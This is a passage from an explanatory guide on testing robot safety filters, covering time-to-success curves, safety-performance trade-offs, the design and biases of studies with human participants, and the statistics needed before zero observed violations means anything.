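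Including failed trials at their actual length can lower the average time, because a robot that drops a part after 10 s ends the trial early. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) includes unsuccessful trials in its averages and notes that a lower time therefore doesn't establish that a robot is more efficient.

A more complete approach is to plot F(t), the share of attempts that have succeeded by time t. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, did this for four learned programs that moved objects between bins with a real arm. A lost or dropped object counts as an attempt that will never succeed. A time-out counts as one that had not yet succeeded when the clock stopped. The average time up to a limit τ is then the area above the curve:

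restricted mean time = ∫ (1 − F(t)) dt, from t = 0 to τ

For filter B, with τ = 180 s, this gives the 114 s in the table. A part dropped after 10 s would add 180 s to the sum, because that job never gets done.

Reasonable summaries of the same curves can rank programs differently, and four such scores in *PhAIL* produced three different winners. The program GR00T completed the most placements within 30 s and had the lowest restricted mean time. OpenPI did best when Arkhangelskiy compared each program with a human operator, object by object, and averaged the ratios. ACT was the most likely to beat the human's time on a single placement, although its restricted mean time was about 24 s longer than GR00T's. The difference between GR00T and OpenPI was not statistically significant, but ACT differed significantly from both. A tester should therefore choose the main score before seeing the results.

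### Costs that the score hides

An error in the unfiltered baseline distorts the progress figure. Thumm and colleagues had to simulate their baseline, so the 93.7% for SARA shield on a real arm is a measured path length divided by a simulated one. Suppose a filtered arm covers 90 m and a simulated unfiltered arm covers 100 m, so the figure is 90%. If a real unfiltered arm would have covered only 95 m, the correct figure is 94.7%. A real unfiltered arm might also hit someone and have to stop, which a simulation of its path alone would leave out.

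When a filter makes a robot less productive, people can hide the loss by working harder. Suppose a worker and a robot each place ten parts in 100 s, and a new filter then halves the robot's speed, so it places only five in that time. If the worker hurries and places 15, the team still finishes in 100 s, and the task time does not show that the robot slowed down. Counting each partner's actions would show the change, and *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) includes this count among its measures. Hurrying may also cause mistakes, so it helps to count those too. *PRO-MIND* (2024), an industrial study, recorded task time, robot idle time, workload, and each time a participant chose the wrong object or failed to place one in time for the robot.

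A filter can also make people bolder. In *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025), 66 people steered a simulated robot through a maze with a joystick, with and without a filter. With the filter on, they had no collisions, finished significantly faster and reported a lower workload. One participant described taking slower, more cautious routes without the filter and shorter, more aggressive ones with it. The time saved therefore comes from both the change in participants' behavior and the filter's direct effect on the robot. In a real workplace, bolder driving could be a problem if the filter's assumptions failed.

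The unfiltered times in the maze study came only from collision-free driving. This excluded delays from collisions, which made the unfiltered runs look faster. But it may also have excluded some of the fastest driving, because people who rush are more likely to crash. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

### A shared-control study with ten people

In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) measured safety, performance and workload in the same trials. In shared autonomy, software blends the operator's command with its own suggestion. The blend can be dangerous even when both inputs are safe. If the operator steers to the left of a post and the software steers to the right, the average may go straight into it. BarrierIK therefore applies a barrier filter after the blending, when the software converts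 the gripper's target position into joint angles.

Ten people wore a headset and used hand controllers to guide a virtual seven-jointed arm. They had to pick up three cubes from among obstacles and put them in a basket. The researchers compared BarrierIK with a control method that ignored obstacles and one that weighed a penalty for closeness to obstacles against other goals. Participants used each method with and without shared autonomy, in random order, and did five trials in each of the six conditions. A trial failed if it took more than three minutes, involved more than five collisions or ended with a cube outside the workspace.

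- **Collisions:** Shared autonomy led to more collisions with both of the other controllers. BarrierIK had the fewest collisions of the three with shared autonomy, and fewer still without it. The researchers did not claim that these differences were significant, given the small sample.
- **Success:** Most conditions had a success rate of about 80%. The penalty controller with shared autonomy did worse and varied more, but no difference between conditions was significant.
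- **Completion time:** The penalty controller with shared autonomy looked faster, but the times covered successful trials only. Guler and colleagues attribute its apparent speed to the missing failures.
- **Workload:** BarrierIK with shared autonomy had the best average on a modified NASA-TLX that also covered control, assistance and safety. The controller that ignored obstacles, without shared autonomy, came second. No difference between conditions was significant.

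The results are promising for BarrierIK, but ten people are too few to rule out a sizeable loss in task performance. The definition of success also mixes task performance with safety. A trial with five collisions could count as a success, so the 80% success rate doesn't measure how many trials were both successful and safe. If trials ended at the sixth collision, that limit would also have lowered the collision counts in the worst conditions.

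The researchers also ran the three controllers without an operator, 40 times on each of two tasks. Among moving obstacles, BarrierIK averaged more collisions than the penalty controller (2.05 versus 1.55), but its collisions were shorter and shallower. BarrierIK also moved the joints more jerkily in both tasks, a drawback that success rates don't measure.

### Plotting the trade-off

Most filters have a setting that makes them more or less cautious, such as α in a barrier filter or the distance at which the arm must brake. Testing each filter at only one setting can be misleading, so it is better to run each at several settings and plot violations against task performance. A point can be discarded if another is better on both axes. The remaining points form the Pareto front, which shows how much task performance drops with each gain in safety.

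*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests safety filters on a simulated arm carrying objects past a battery. A run counted as hazardous if the object came within 20 mm of both terminals at once. One filter intervened when the object was too close to both terminals, and another when it was too close to either. With a 5 mm margin, the hazard rates were 31.2% for the first filter and 8.0% for the second, but this difference came mainly from the choice of margin. When the first filter had a 20 mm margin and the second a 10 mm margin, both had a hazard rate of 1.6% and almost the same task success (42.7% and 44.3%).

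The choice of fallback mattered much more. The table shows four fallbacks for the filter that checks both terminals, each tested with a 20 mm margin in 192 runs.

| Fallback | Task success | Hazardous runs | Intervention share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Move away from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Make a small correction to the command | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
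| Try a fixed list of alternatives | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding still reduced the number of successful runs by about two-thirds and was no safer than moving away. The small correction had the lowest intervention share but almost nine times as many hazardous runs as moving away, probably because it left the object close to the terminals. Choosing the filter with the lowest intervention share would have been a mistake here.

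*Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) found that, past some point, making a filter stricter may keep lowering task performance without improving safety. The sensible choice is then the setting with the best task performance among the safest ones.

### How much performance may a filter cost?

A tester should decide before the trials how much lost performance is acceptable, and can base this margin on the job. If a robot packs 60 boxes an hour without the filter and the production line needs 54, the filter may reduce output by up to 10%. The trials then have to show, using a non-inferiority test, that the loss is smaller than this margin.

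Agarwal chose in advance a margin of 3 percentage points for any change in task success. In the tests with moving hazards, collisions fell from 65.6% to 27.3% with the filter, while task success went from 62.9% to 61.4%. The drop in success was not statistically significant, but the data weren't precise enough to show that the true difference was within 3 points either way. Without the margin, the non-significant drop could easily have been reported as no effect on performance.

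### Why one score is not enough

A single score for safety and performance makes filters easy to rank, but the ranking depends on the weights. If a tester scores Cao and colleagues' fallbacks as the success rate minus w times the hazard rate, then with w = 1, moving away scores 41.1 and trying alternatives scores 28.1. With w = 0.3, moving away scores 42.2 and trying alternatives scores 43.4. Trying alternatives now ranks higher despite having nearly 14 times as many hazardous runs, a difference that readers can't see from the scores alone.

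Multiplying a task score by a safety score can reward a robot for stopping early. The public leaderboard for the driving simulator CARLA used to multiply the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor that shrank with every infraction. Suppose a car's infractions reduce its penalty factor by 20% for each kilometre it drives on a 10 km route. The car scores 100 × 0.8¹⁰ = 10.7 if it finishes the route, but 40 × 0.8⁴ = 16.4 if it stops after 4 km. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) identified this incentive and proposed a different formula. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), a later version of the leaderboard changed the penalty to encourage finishing the route.

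A weighted score is less of a problem when readers can also see the separate results. *Layered Safety* (2026) compares collision-avoidance filters by the smallest safety margin during an encounter and by how far each filter departs from the desired command. It uses a weighted sum to choose a design but also shows the trade-off as a Pareto front, so readers with different priorities can choose a different design.

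## How is a study with real participants run, and what distorts it?

A simulated person can repeat the same task under every filter setting without changing, but real participants improve with practice, get tired and try to guess what the researchers want. Unless the study's design accounts for these changes, they can look like effects of the filter.

### A race with three groups of drivers

The racing study by Oh and colleagues at Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute shows how researchers can deal with some of these problems. The 83 participants drove a simulated car around the Silverstone circuit and could try to overtake a single, less powerful opponent. In the main session, 29 people had a barrier filter, which intervenes early and gently; 29 had a switching filter, which intervenes only at the last moment; and 25 had no filter. Both filters used the same learned safety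 value, so they differed only in how they intervened.

The researchers asked everyone about their driving experience and used the answers to balance the groups. On a five-point scale, where 2 meant ordinary driving but no racing, the group averages ranged from 2.17 to 2.28. Everyone then drove three sessions:

| Session | Length | Assistance | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | None | Baseline for each driver |
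| 2 | 10 minutes | Barrier filter, switching filter or none | Comparison of the groups |
| 3 | 5 minutes | None | Check for over-reliance |

The baseline helps separate the effect of the filter from the effect of practice. Suppose drivers with a filter go from 1.0 failures per minute in the first session to 0.2 in the second, while drivers without one go from 1.0 to 0.7. Practice accounts for 0.3 of the 0.8 improvement with the filter, and the filter accounts for the other 0.5.

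The researchers told all participants that the first session had no assistance and that they might receive AI assistance in the second. A driver who expects help may take more risks, even if there is none. If only the filtered groups had expected help, the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of the filter from the effect of expecting help.

This precaution only partly worked. Whenever a filter changed a command, arrows on the screen showed the size and direction of the change, so drivers with a filter could tell they had one. The arrows also showed drivers how to correct their mistakes, which may explain some of the improvement over driving with no filter. A fourth group that saw the arrows but kept full control would have separated the effect of the arrows from the effect of the filter's changes.

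After the second session, even the drivers without a filter, who had no assistant, had to rate the "AI Assistant" for trustworthiness and competence. The drivers with the switching filter did not give significantly higher ratings than these unassisted drivers.

### What the filters changed

| Measure | Barrier filter against no filter | Barrier filter against switching filter |
|---|---|---|
| Times off the track per minute | Significantly fewer | No significant difference |
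| Collisions per minute near the other car | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| All failures per minute | Significantly fewer | No significant difference |
| Confidence in driving safely | Significantly higher | No significant difference |
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
| Feeling of smoothness | No significant difference | Significantly higher |
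| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

The barrier filter intervened for 30.3% of the session and the switching filter for 19.7%. But the barrier filter changed the driver's command less on average, by 0.184 compared with 0.305 for the switching filter, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1. If these averages include the time when the filters were inactive, as the study's histogram does, the average intervention was about 0.6 with the barrier filter and 1.5 with the switching filter. Drivers apparently minded frequent small corrections less than occasional large ones.

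The collision result is harder to interpret because, as Oh and colleagues suggest, going off the track may have hidden some collisions. Participants often overtook in places where real racing drivers wouldn't, passed the other car without touching it and then left the track because they were going too fast. Once off the track, the car couldn't hit anyone, and the simulator then put it back on the track at a standstill.

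This can make a good filter look bad. Suppose ten unfiltered cars are heading for a collision, but six leave the track first, so only four collisions are logged. A filter that keeps all ten cars on the track and prevents half of the collisions would still have five. Counting all failures together avoids this problem, since the total falls from ten to five. In the real study, this total was significantly lower with the barrier filter than with no filter.

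A second explanation is that the filters gave limited protection against the other car. The researchers did not train them to expect a hostile opponent, because a car that always guarded against being rammed could never overtake.

Some of the questionnaire results are also weaker than they look. Participants rated their agreement with two opposite statements about each quality, such as "The AI Assistant's actions were predictable" and "The AI Assistant's actions surprised me at times". If both measure the same thing, people who agree with one should disagree with the other. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of this consistency, should usually be at least 0.7. It was 0.716 for the feeling of control but only 0.175 for predictability. The finding that drivers rated the switching filter significantly less predictable than unassisted driving therefore deserves little weight.

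Oh and colleagues also conclude that the barrier filter did not compromise drivers' control compared with no filter. Unassisted drivers reported the most control on average, though the difference was not significant. With groups of 29 and 25, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of control.

### Did drivers come to rely on the filter?

A driver who always brakes too late may never learn to brake on time if a filter corrects the mistake. The third session removed the filter to check for this problem.

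The unassisted group's average final lap time improved from session to session. Both filtered groups were fastest in the second session, and in the third they were slightly slower than the unassisted group. None of the differences in lap time were significant, and Oh and colleagues describe the pattern only as a possible tendency towards over-reliance.

The five-minute session was also too short to test the idea well. A lap took about three minutes, so most drivers had time for only one full lap, and they had to get used to driving without a filter during the same lap that measured their skill. A longer session could show whether they caught up after a few laps, which would suggest that they had needed to readjust rather than that they had failed to learn. For a safety filter, failures in the third session would also matter more than lap times, because a driver who has come to rely on the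 filter may drive fast but unsafely.

### What the simulated race could not show

Crashing in the simulator only wasted a few seconds, so people could attempt risky overtakes that they might never try in a real car. The study therefore tested the filters against reckless commands, but its unfiltered failure rate is weak evidence about real driving. The seat didn't move, so participants couldn't feel jolts, and the researchers asked whether the drive felt "smooth" rather than "comfortable".

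The car was simulated too, and the filters had learned their safety value in the same simulator, on the same track and in the same perfect weather. The car they controlled therefore matched the car they were built for. On the real automated car X1, slow steering caused a mismatch of this kind, which undermined the guarantee. The near-zero failure rate with the barrier filter shows that it could handle 29 people's driving in that simulator, but not that it would work on a wet road with worn tyres.

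### One condition each, or all of them?

Oh and colleagues gave each driver only one filter, or none. The alternative is to give every participant every condition. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) had 18 people each do household tasks with two versions of a robot, for 20 to 30 minutes per version. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in skill between people, so the study needs fewer participants. But the first session may affect the second.

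Testing conditions in the same order for every participant is the riskiest choice. In *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021), people carried a table 12 times with another person and then 12 times with a robot. This order teaches the task well, but it would distort a comparison of the two partners, because people had already practised 12 times before working with the robot. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) avoids this problem by choosing the robot's program at random for each of ten trials.

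A random or balanced order cancels the general effect of practice, but not an effect that one condition has on the next. Suppose people have 6 near misses an hour without a filter and 2 with one, and that practice prevents one near miss an hour in the second session. Suppose also that driving with the filter makes people bolder, which adds 2 near misses an hour if they then drive without it.

| Order | First session | Second session |
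|---|---|---|
| No filter, then filter | 6 without filter | 1 with filter |
| Filter, then no filter | 2 with filter | 7 without filter |

The averages are 6.5 near misses an hour without the filter and 1.5 with it, a difference of 5, although the filter prevents only 4. Comparing only the first sessions gives the correct difference but throws away half the data.

Participants who try every condition may also realise that the treatments are supposed to produce different results, and act accordingly (Orne, 1969, *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*). Giving everyone every condition is reasonable for comparing brief robot movements, but one condition per person is better when a filter may change how people behave afterwards.

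### Who takes part

Oh and colleagues recruited unpaid students, staff and faculty at their own institution, which is typical. Fischer notes in *Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* that laboratory studies attract people interested in new technology, who are likely to be university students and staff. Field studies can reach other people, but conditions in places such as shopping malls vary so much that researchers may need hundreds of interactions to identify an effect.

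A student sample can bias a safety test in either direction. Young people may get out of a robot's way more quickly than older workers, which makes the filter look safer. They may also reach faster, which makes the assumed human limits look worse. The tester can't detect either error from the results, so the study needs at least some participants who resemble the intended users.

Experience with robots matters as well as age. In *Safe Spot* (2024), people walked past a four-legged robot that looked either dominant or submissive. Those who had already met the robot in person felt less safe, though this earlier contact was not related to how they moved around it. A study of newcomers could therefore overestimate how safe a factory's existing staff would feel.

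### Trusting the laboratory

Even a representative participant knows that they are in a study. Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which participants infer what the researchers expect, including the setting, the instructions and the procedure. In one experiment Orne describes, researchers asked people to pick up a poisonous snake or take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with their bare hands. They complied because they assumed, correctly, that the researchers had taken precautions.

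Someone who reaches past a moving robot arm in a laboratory may trust the university not to injure them and give no thought to the filter. If so, the study could overestimate how close people would come to the same arm in a factory, or how safe they would feel beside it.

Poston, Lucas and colleagues (2016), in *Does the Safety Demand Characteristic Influence Human-Robot Interaction?*, tested this idea with 19 people. They gave participants consent forms that described different levels of risk, and a distracting task to hide the purpose of the study. They expected people to feel less safe after reading the changed form. They report that people viewed features of the robot differently depending on the risk described. This suggests that a consent form can influence opinions of a robot, but it doesn't establish that laboratories make people feel safer or take more risks, and 19 participants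 are too few to estimate either effect precisely. Many people also barely read consent forms, so changing the wording is a weak way to change what they believe about the danger.

Participants may also distort results by guessing the hypothesis, but the evidence is mixed. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* presents two experiments and argues that this can affect measured performance as well as opinions, even when a computer runs the study. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports tests with 2,254 people. Telling participants the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed their behaviour. These tests were online and didn't place participants next to a robot arm, so the result doesn't settle whether people take more risks when they trust a laboratory to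 protect them.

Measuring participants' bodies instead of asking their opinions may not solve the problem. Orne describes a lie-detector experiment that measured changes in skin conductance. Researchers told one group that only habitual liars could fool the machine, and another that intelligent, mature people could. This gave the first group a reason to want to be caught and the second a reason to want to escape detection. After a first round, they told some people in each group that the machine had caught them and others that it hadn't. In the second round, people reacted more strongly if the first result had disappointed them. A rise in a participant's skin conductance near a robot may likewise depend on what the participant thinks the experiment is for.

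A simple precaution is to ask participants afterwards what they thought would have happened if they had left their hand in the robot's path. If most answer that somebody would have stopped the robot, the study measured their trust in that person as well as in the filter.

### The person with the stop button

Often somebody really would have stopped the robot. In the study of arm positions by Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027), in *CALM*, a hardware emergency stop was available throughout. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), where a robot handed people ingredients for an omelette, participants had a safety button within reach.

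These precautions are sensible, but each press may remove an event that the study was meant to count. Suppose an experimenter supervises equally long tests of two filters:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 3 | 4 |
| Experimenter's stops | 9 | 1 |
| Violations if every stop prevented one | 12 | 5 |

Filter A has fewer violations, but the experimenter had to press the stop button nine times. Without those stops, its total might have been from 3 to 12, compared with 4 or 5 for filter B. A report that gives only the first row would make filter A look better, even though it needed more stops. To narrow the range, the tester can simulate what would have happened after each press.

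The experimenter's expectations can also influence the result. An experimenter who knows the filter is off will probably press the button sooner, which prevents violations in the unfiltered trials and makes the filter look less useful. If they trust the filter, they may wait longer when it is on. *Experimental studies of human–robot interaction* (2021) lists experimenter bias among the threats to such research. The person holding the button should follow a written rule about when to press it and, where possible, not know which filter is running.

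A stop by the experimenter is different from a stop by the robot. In the table-carrying study, the robot stopped if a participant steered it too close to an obstacle, and the researchers recorded this as an "interaction failure". In a filter test, the same stop would count as an intervention, and possibly as a success, because it avoided a collision even though it interrupted the task.

A study can remove the supervisor when the robot can't do much harm. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), the researcher left the room and participants completed a task alone with the robot, though they could end the session at any time. A study of a fast industrial arm needs another solution, such as a backup stop that triggers only after the filter has failed. If the filter must keep the arm 30 cm from a person, an independent system could stop the arm before it comes within 15 cm.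 The tester can then record the filter's violations between 30 and 15 cm without letting the arm touch anyone. This doesn't work for a filter that permits contact, because a violation would itself be harmful contact.

### Acting careless

A worker may walk into a robot's path only once in several weeks, so researchers often ask someone to do it on purpose. In the humanoid study described earlier, operators deliberately steered a tool towards the wrong switch. Staged events like these are repeatable and test whether the filter reacts to a known threat.

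A participant who intrudes on purpose knows where the robot is, knows that it is supposed to stop, and is ready to pull back if it doesn't. A distracted worker may keep reaching after the arm has started to brake. At 1.6 m/s, a hand that stops 0.2 s earlier ends up 32 cm further away, which is more than the margin many filters leave. Staged intrusions can therefore make a filter look safer than it is, but they can also make it look less safe if the participant lunges faster than any worker would.

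Researchers can get closer to real inattention by giving people an absorbing task and letting the robot approach without warning. The startle study by Kirschner and colleagues used a quiz for this. But after the robot's first approach, participants knew what might happen. Each participant can therefore be caught unprepared only once, so a study of 100 such surprises needs 100 people.

### The first hour and the first year

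The opposite problem is that people may have too little time to get used to the robot. Oh and colleagues tested each filter for ten minutes per driver, and an ordinary laboratory session lasts about an hour. Sessions this short can't show what happens over months at a worktable, when a person may learn exactly how close they can reach before the arm stops and begin to rely on it stopping.

A simple model shows how little of this a short study may capture. Suppose a worker's habits move steadily closer to their final state, so that the share of the change completed after t hours beside the robot is:

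share completed = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is the time a worker takes to complete about 63% of the change. If τ is 40 hours, or one working week, a one-hour session captures 2.5% of the change. A tester who compared the first and last ten minutes of that session would probably see no difference and might wrongly conclude that people don't become bolder.

Longer sessions help only a little, since even an eight-hour day would capture 18%. It is more useful to bring the same people back after several weeks of work with the robot and measure how close and how fast they reach each time. Without these return visits, a study covers only people who are new to the robot, and the filter's results may not hold once they are used to it.

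### What an ethics board will allow

Before a study starts, an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, weighs the risk to participants against the value of the research. Participants normally have to know about the risks, agree to them and be free to leave without penalty, as they were in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*. Committees can approve studies that put a moving robot beside a person, and even ones that involve mild discomfort or temporary deception, if the researchers limit the danger and explain any deception afterwards. They are very unlikely to approve a study with a real chance of serious injury just to measure how often it happens.

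This rules out some of the most informative conditions:

| Condition | What it would show | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Fast arm with no filter | How many injuries the filter prevents | Simulated baseline |
| Filter with a serious known fault | Whether people notice in time | The same fault in virtual reality |
| Exhausted worker beside a dangerous machine | What happens when attention fails | Simulator or harmless robot |
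| Hard contact with a frail person | Whether the contact limits protect them | Measuring instruments |

Each substitute brings back a problem from the other kinds of test. For example, the simulated baseline depends on a human model, and virtual reality removes the fear of injury.

Informed consent also changes the behaviour researchers want to observe. The more dangerous a study is, the more clearly they have to warn participants, and people who have just read a warning are likely to be more careful than a worker at the end of a shift. A test of genuine carelessness therefore has to use a robot that is harmless even if the filter fails.

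Testers often slow the robot down to make it harmless, and the handovers in *Believing in BERT* were slower than those between people for this reason. But braking distance depends on the square of the speed, so an arm that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 cm to stop from 1 m/s and only 2.5 cm from 0.5 m/s. A filter that brakes slightly too late could therefore pass every trial at half speed and fail at full speed. People may also stand closer to a slow arm, so adjusting for braking distance alone can't correct for the lower speed.

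### Feeling safe and being safe

Physical safety depends on what the robot could do to a person, while perceived safety, or how safe the person feels, depends on what they believe and notice. According to Haney, Ammons and Choi, perceived safety varies with a mobile robot's appearance, size and noise, how close it comes, and which side it passes on. A quieter motor, for example, may make people feel safer without changing the danger.

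Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, tried to connect the two kinds of safety with a single formula. If a robot is moving towards a person, the model gives a score of:

score = ((d − v²/(2A) − D_min)/(D_max − D_min))^ρ

Here d is the distance to the person, v the speed of approach and A the robot's maximum braking. D_min is the smallest allowed distance, for example 0.46 m, and D_max is a distance at which the person should be safe, for example 3.7 m. The model limits the score to between 0 and 1, where 1 is safest. The exponent ρ adjusts the score to how safe each person feels, and a lower ρ means the person feels safe at a shorter distance.

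Suppose a robot that can brake at 1 m/s² is 1.5 m away and approaching at 0.75 m/s. The score is 0.23 with ρ = 1 and 0.66 with ρ = 0.29, but the danger is the same because the robot's speed, distance and brakes haven't changed. A filter that used the higher score to justify a shorter stopping distance would be treating a person's confidence as if it improved the robot's braking.

The researchers fitted ρ to the answers of 61 people from one university, with an average age of 20. In a mock rescue, 31 played casualties whom a wheeled robot collected and carried, and 30 watched as bystanders. Each person took part in six trips, two each in slow, fast and remotely controlled modes. On a five-point scale, casualties rated their safety as the robot approached at 3.85 on average, lower than the bystanders' 4.29. Yet the average ρ was 0.29 for casualties and 0.97 for bystanders, which would seem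 to suggest that the casualties felt safer. Their ρ was low because the robot had to come right up to them, and fitting fairly high ratings at such short distances required a low value.

The results for repeated trips also conflict. For casualties, the model's average score fell from 0.88 on the first trip in each mode to 0.83 on the second, and Pandey and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure reduced felt safety. But the casualties' own average rating rose from 3.58 to 4.11. The model's score also depends on distance and speed, so it could have fallen because the robot moved differently on the second trip. People's own ratings are better evidence of felt safety than a score calculated partly from the robot's movement, and these ratings suggest that the casualties grew more comfortable.

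The 2026 study of 111 people by Lopez and colleagues separates physical safety from people's impressions more clearly. For every style of movement, the controller required the arm to be able to stop before a predicted collision. The arm still looked more hesitant to participants when it slowed down than when it sped up, while the avoidance distance had no significant effect on such impressions. A designer who wanted the arm to look confident might therefore make it speed up near people, but a faster arm would hit someone with more energy if the prediction were wrong.

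That study didn't measure how safe participants felt, which Lopez and colleagues leave to future work. How hesitant or confident a robot looks doesn't reliably show how safe people feel near it, so a questionnaire needs to ask about safety directly. *Post-Interaction Questionnaire*, a form from a US study, does this with the statement "I felt safe when working next to the robot". It asks separately whether the robot moved too fast or came too close, which gives the designer some idea of what to change.

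People's feelings don't always match their behavior. In *Safe Spot*, people felt safer near the submissive-looking robot than near the dominant-looking one, but moved around both in the same way. Gao and colleagues had 41 seated people click a mouse to stop an approaching humanoid robot when it was as close as they found comfortable. A narrower room made people less comfortable overall, but had no detectable effect on where they stopped the robot.

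When the robot's arms were stretched 45 cm forward, people gave lower comfort ratings and stopped it 31 to 36 cm further away than when its arms were down. But the extra distance was less than the 45 cm reach, so the robot's hands, the part most likely to hit someone, ended up 9 to 14 cm closer to people than the front of its body had been with its arms down.

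## How many trials are needed before an absence of violations means something?

Studies with real participants are usually small, and a good filter rarely fails, so many of these studies end without a violation. The filter may never fail, or it may fail fairly often but happen not to during the study. The number of trials determines how high the true violation rate could plausibly be.

### The rule of three

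Let p be the chance of a violation in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons for n above 30, as a reminder that an operation with no recorded complications may still cause them.

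| Trials without a violation | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval uses 0.025 in place of 0.05, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n, so a report should state which it uses.

Suppose 30 people each reach into a robot's workspace 10 times, and none of the 300 reaches leads to a violation. The 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is then about 1%. At that rate, a worker who reaches in 200 times a shift would have two violations per shift on average.

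The same reasoning applies to exposure time. If violations occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in a time T is e^(−λT), and the upper limit on λ is about 3/T. In the racing study, the 29 people with the barrier filter drove for 290 minutes in total. Even if none of them had failed, the true rate could have been as high as 0.6 failures an hour.

Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. Showing that software has a failure rate of one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure (*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026)). For the aviation threshold of one failure in a billion flight hours, that would mean about 340,000 years of non-stop flying. Evidence for rates this low has to come mainly from proofs and from knowledge of how the parts fail.

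A single violation greatly increases the number of trials needed. To show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%, a tester needs 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails or 105 if two fail, according to *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on evaluating learned programs.

### Three hundred trials by thirty people

The 1% limit assumes that the 300 reaches are independent, but 10 reaches by one person are not. Someone who moves cautiously the first time will probably do so the other nine times. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, a medical survey with the same problem, describes the extreme case, in which all the members of a group are identical and measuring more than one adds no information.

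Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of trials per person, and ρ is the correlation between trials by the same person. With 10 trials per person and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The 300 trials give about as much information as 81 independent ones, so the upper limit rises from 1% to 3.7%. The table shows results for other designs at the same correlation.

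| Design | Total trials | Effective trials | Upper limit (3/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 people, 10 trials each | 300 | 81 | 3.7% |
| 30 people, 100 trials each | 3,000 | 98 | 3.1% |
| 100 people, 3 trials each | 300 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 300 people, 1 trial each | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |

Running ten times as many trials with the same 30 people barely lowers the limit, and no number of extra trials with them could bring it below 3%. Recruiting more people lowers it much more.

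The tester can't estimate ρ from a study with no violations, because every trial had the same result. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that values of ρ vary widely but mostly lie between 0 and 0.20, though those values describe groups of students rather than repeated reaches by one person. The tester could estimate ρ from a more common event, such as near misses, or report the limit for several values of ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the 30 people give a limit of 1.9%. The correction is only approximate for very rare events.

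Trials can also be correlated because they share equipment or operators, or because the robot runs continuously, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, dealt with this by switching their robot off and on between trials and letting it cool for at least a minute. Researchers have no equivalent way to make a participant forget the previous trial.

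### Comparing two filters

Showing that one filter has fewer violations than another takes far more trials than most human studies can run. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of independent trials needed for each filter is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 trials per filter. If each participant does 10 trials with one filter and ρ is 0.3, the design effect raises this to about 8,600 trials, or 860 people, per filter.

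Comparing filters on common events takes far fewer trials. Distinguishing a 20% rate from a 10% rate takes about 200 independent trials per filter, so a modest study can compare filters on near misses or needless interventions even if it can't compare them on violations.

Testers must guess the size of the difference before planning a study, and basing that guess on simulated people is risky. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compares the results of behavioural studies with those from participants simulated by AI. One version of the simulation exaggerated the effects so much that only 3 to 20 people per condition seemed necessary. The effects in real people required 21 to 145, excluding one study where the real effect was close to zero. A filter study planned from similarly exaggerated effects would probably be too small to detect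 the real difference.

### "No significant difference" and "equally safe"

Suppose two filters each undergo 50 independent trials, and the first has no violations while the second has three. This difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Even five violations against none would narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.056), although a 10% violation rate would be alarming. Likewise, the racing study's non-significant collision result doesn't show that the filter had no effect on collisions.

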